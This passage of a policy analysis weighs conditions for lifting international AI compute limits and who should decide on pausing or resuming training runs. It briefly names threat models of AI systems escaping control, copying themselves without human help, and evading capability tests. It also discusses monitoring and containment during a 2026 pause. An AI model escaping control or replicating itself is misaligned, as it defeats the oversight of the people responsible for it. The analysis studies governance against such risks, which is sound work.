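"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. One version of a preparedness test would rely on a council of experts. Member governments could ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement, and end the limits if they no longer made a substantial difference. But a government might care more about unemployment than the council does, or be more willing to take risks, and would resent being bound by the council's answer. Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize problems. Another version would require each government to submit a plan for handling advanced AI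 in its own country.

Finke does not add up his ratings, but if he did, the highest-scoring option would depend on how he weighted the tests. If low, medium and high are worth one, two and three points and all four tests count equally, the fixed time limit scores highest, with 9 points out of 12. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, progress in preparedness scores highest, with 23 out of 30, followed by an absence of incidents with 21 and the time limit with 19. Someone who prefers sunset clauses and someone who wants proof of safety could therefore accept every rating in the table and still disagree.

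The high accuracy rating for preparedness is also generous. It fits the idea, since a world that has solved the safety problems is by definition safer. But the available safety tests miss too much for the rating to fit any condition that could be written today, including the four that Scher and colleagues suggest.

His tests are also useful for the cases of 2026. OpenAI's "when we are confident" might be an accurate condition if the people there judge well and honestly, but outsiders cannot verify it. The fix for one bypass, made before the export controls were lifted, was easy to verify but covered only a small part of what might make a model dangerous.

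### Finke's recommendation, and what happens if nobody agrees

Since nobody can yet write a good condition for lifting the restrictions, Finke would have a new organisation work on one during the agreement's five-year term. Its proposals would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members did not accept the proposals, they would have to choose between extending the agreement for two years and ending it. A member could withdraw at any time because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

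Finke's proposal is modeled on the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states committed themselves mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Members would agree on limits first and decide later how to relax them. In the meantime, they would learn how the limits affect safety research.

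This is a sensible way to start when the alternative is to guess. But the recommendation has no rating on accuracy, the test that Finke considers most important, so the table can't be used to show that it is sound. Whether it works depends on what the organisation comes up with and whether the members accept it.

The limits may also not last five years. Governments could keep a cap of 10²⁴ operations equally strict for that long without policing very small groups of chips only if algorithms improved at the slowest rate estimated in the previous section. An organisation that proposed its first conditions after two years could still relax or tighten limits that mattered.

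Requiring all members to agree is the larger problem. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33. If each had a 95% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept would be 0.95³³, or about 18%. The real chance would be higher, because NATO countries would negotiate together and small ones would come under pressure. Finke mentions that the members could instead let a smaller group decide. If only the United States and China had to accept, the chance would be about 90% under the same assumption.

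Because the limits end if governments disagree, a government that wanted to resume unrestricted training could reject every set of conditions, however reasonable, and then refuse the extension. A government that thought AI was still too dangerous could not keep the limits in place on its own. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has the opposite bias, because it lets either the United States or China veto any relaxation.

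Finke doesn't go that far because he expects a state that feels trapped to break the agreement, and in his scenario nobody can physically stop it. A default between the two might give both sides a reason to bargain. For example, if the members could not agree after five years, the cap could triple once a year while inspections continued. Those who wanted to race would get much less than they hoped for, and those who wanted to keep the limits would see them loosened gradually instead of all at once. This example is invented and has its own weakness, since a few years of such increases might be enough to produce a dangerous model.

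The withdrawal clause could undo the rest of the agreement. It requires four months' notice, which Finke based on how fast an outsider could build a large data centre. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. But the United States and China already have the data centres, so either could spend the four months preparing its first large run. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships and their guns and had a long minimum term. It remained in force until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice.

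Finke also sees a way to avoid relaxation conditions. States could restrict only the dangerous abilities, for instance by banning systems that can copy themselves without human help. Such a rule would not have to be loosened as safety improved, but it would require tests that developers cannot fool, which is why he prefers limits on compute for now. OpenAI's thresholds would require such tests too.

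### Company, government, outside assessor or international body

A good condition still needs someone to judge whether it has been met. The four main candidates have different strengths:

| Decider | Information | Incentive | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | Best, including unreleased models and internal incidents | Delay costs money and market position, though so does another incident | Its own board, and the public if it discloses enough |
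| A government | What companies share and its own testers find | Public safety, but also the national lead in AI | Courts, legislature and voters |
| An outside assessor | As good as its access | Its reputation for accuracy, but also its fees and continued access | Whoever hired it, unless the law adds duties |
| An international body | What members and inspectors provide | The mixed interests of its members | Member governments, and the public only through them |

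Companies behaved better in 2026 than a cynic would expect. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work without being ordered to. OpenAI reported great cost and delays, and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. A regulator that knew less might have stopped the wrong projects or delayed harmless ones for longer.

But OpenAI itself argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. That is an argument against leaving the decision to companies, because the competitive pressure is greatest when a rival is about to overtake them. It also matters who makes the final decision inside the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal experts recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The September guidelines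 are stricter because any one of several leaders can stop a run.

Suppose three reviewers can each veto a run, and each has a 70% chance of recognizing a dangerous run and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, together they would stop 97% of dangerous runs but also block 27% of safe ones. If all three read the same safety case and work for the same employer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the result will be closer to that of a single reviewer. Giving one of the three vetoes to someone outside the company would therefore add more protection than giving a fourth to another executive.

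Governments have the authority to take that outside role, and people can challenge their decisions in court or vote them out. But governments' incentives are less predictable. The Trump administration restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, yet by September the president was ruling out measures to slow AI because of competition with China. A government could lift a restriction too early because it wants to stay ahead of a rival, or keep one to punish a company it dislikes. Published criteria would make both easier to detect, but the June order came with none that Anthropic could cite. Amodei's proposal to let an agency block releases would at least tie the agency's decisions to four named risks.

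An outside assessor can be more independent than the company and more expert than most officials. In August, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra, and its September guidelines would give auditors enough access to check a safety case. Neither arrangement lets the outsiders decide whether training resumes, which limits the good they can do but also protects them from some of the pressure to approve. An assessor will find it hard to refuse an approval worth billions to a client, especially if the client can choose another assessor next year. Credit-rating agencies faced that problem before 2008, when issuers of mortgage securities paid them for ratings and many top-rated securities later failed. If an industry fund or a public body assigned the assessors, they would depend less on the companies they assess.

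An international body is the only candidate that could reassure rival countries, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept the other's word that a model is safe. But it would also be the least informed candidate and the slowest to act. If it needed consensus, one member could paralyse it, as Russia and China did with the UN committee on Iran. Finke's division of labour, in which the body proposes and the states decide, keeps governments from feeling overruled but leaves the body with little power if they disagree.

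Different parties can decide when to stop and when to resume. Stopping has to be fast, and a mistaken stop of a few days usually does little harm, so it makes sense to let a company's monitoring team, an assessor or a government each order one alone. Resuming can wait for a second opinion. In the September pause, for example, OpenAI could have stopped on its own authority, as it did, then sent its evidence on containment to an assessor it had not chosen, and published both the evidence and the assessor's view before 1 October. Even if the assessor had needed another two weeks, training would have restarted about a week before the public actually learned of the restart.
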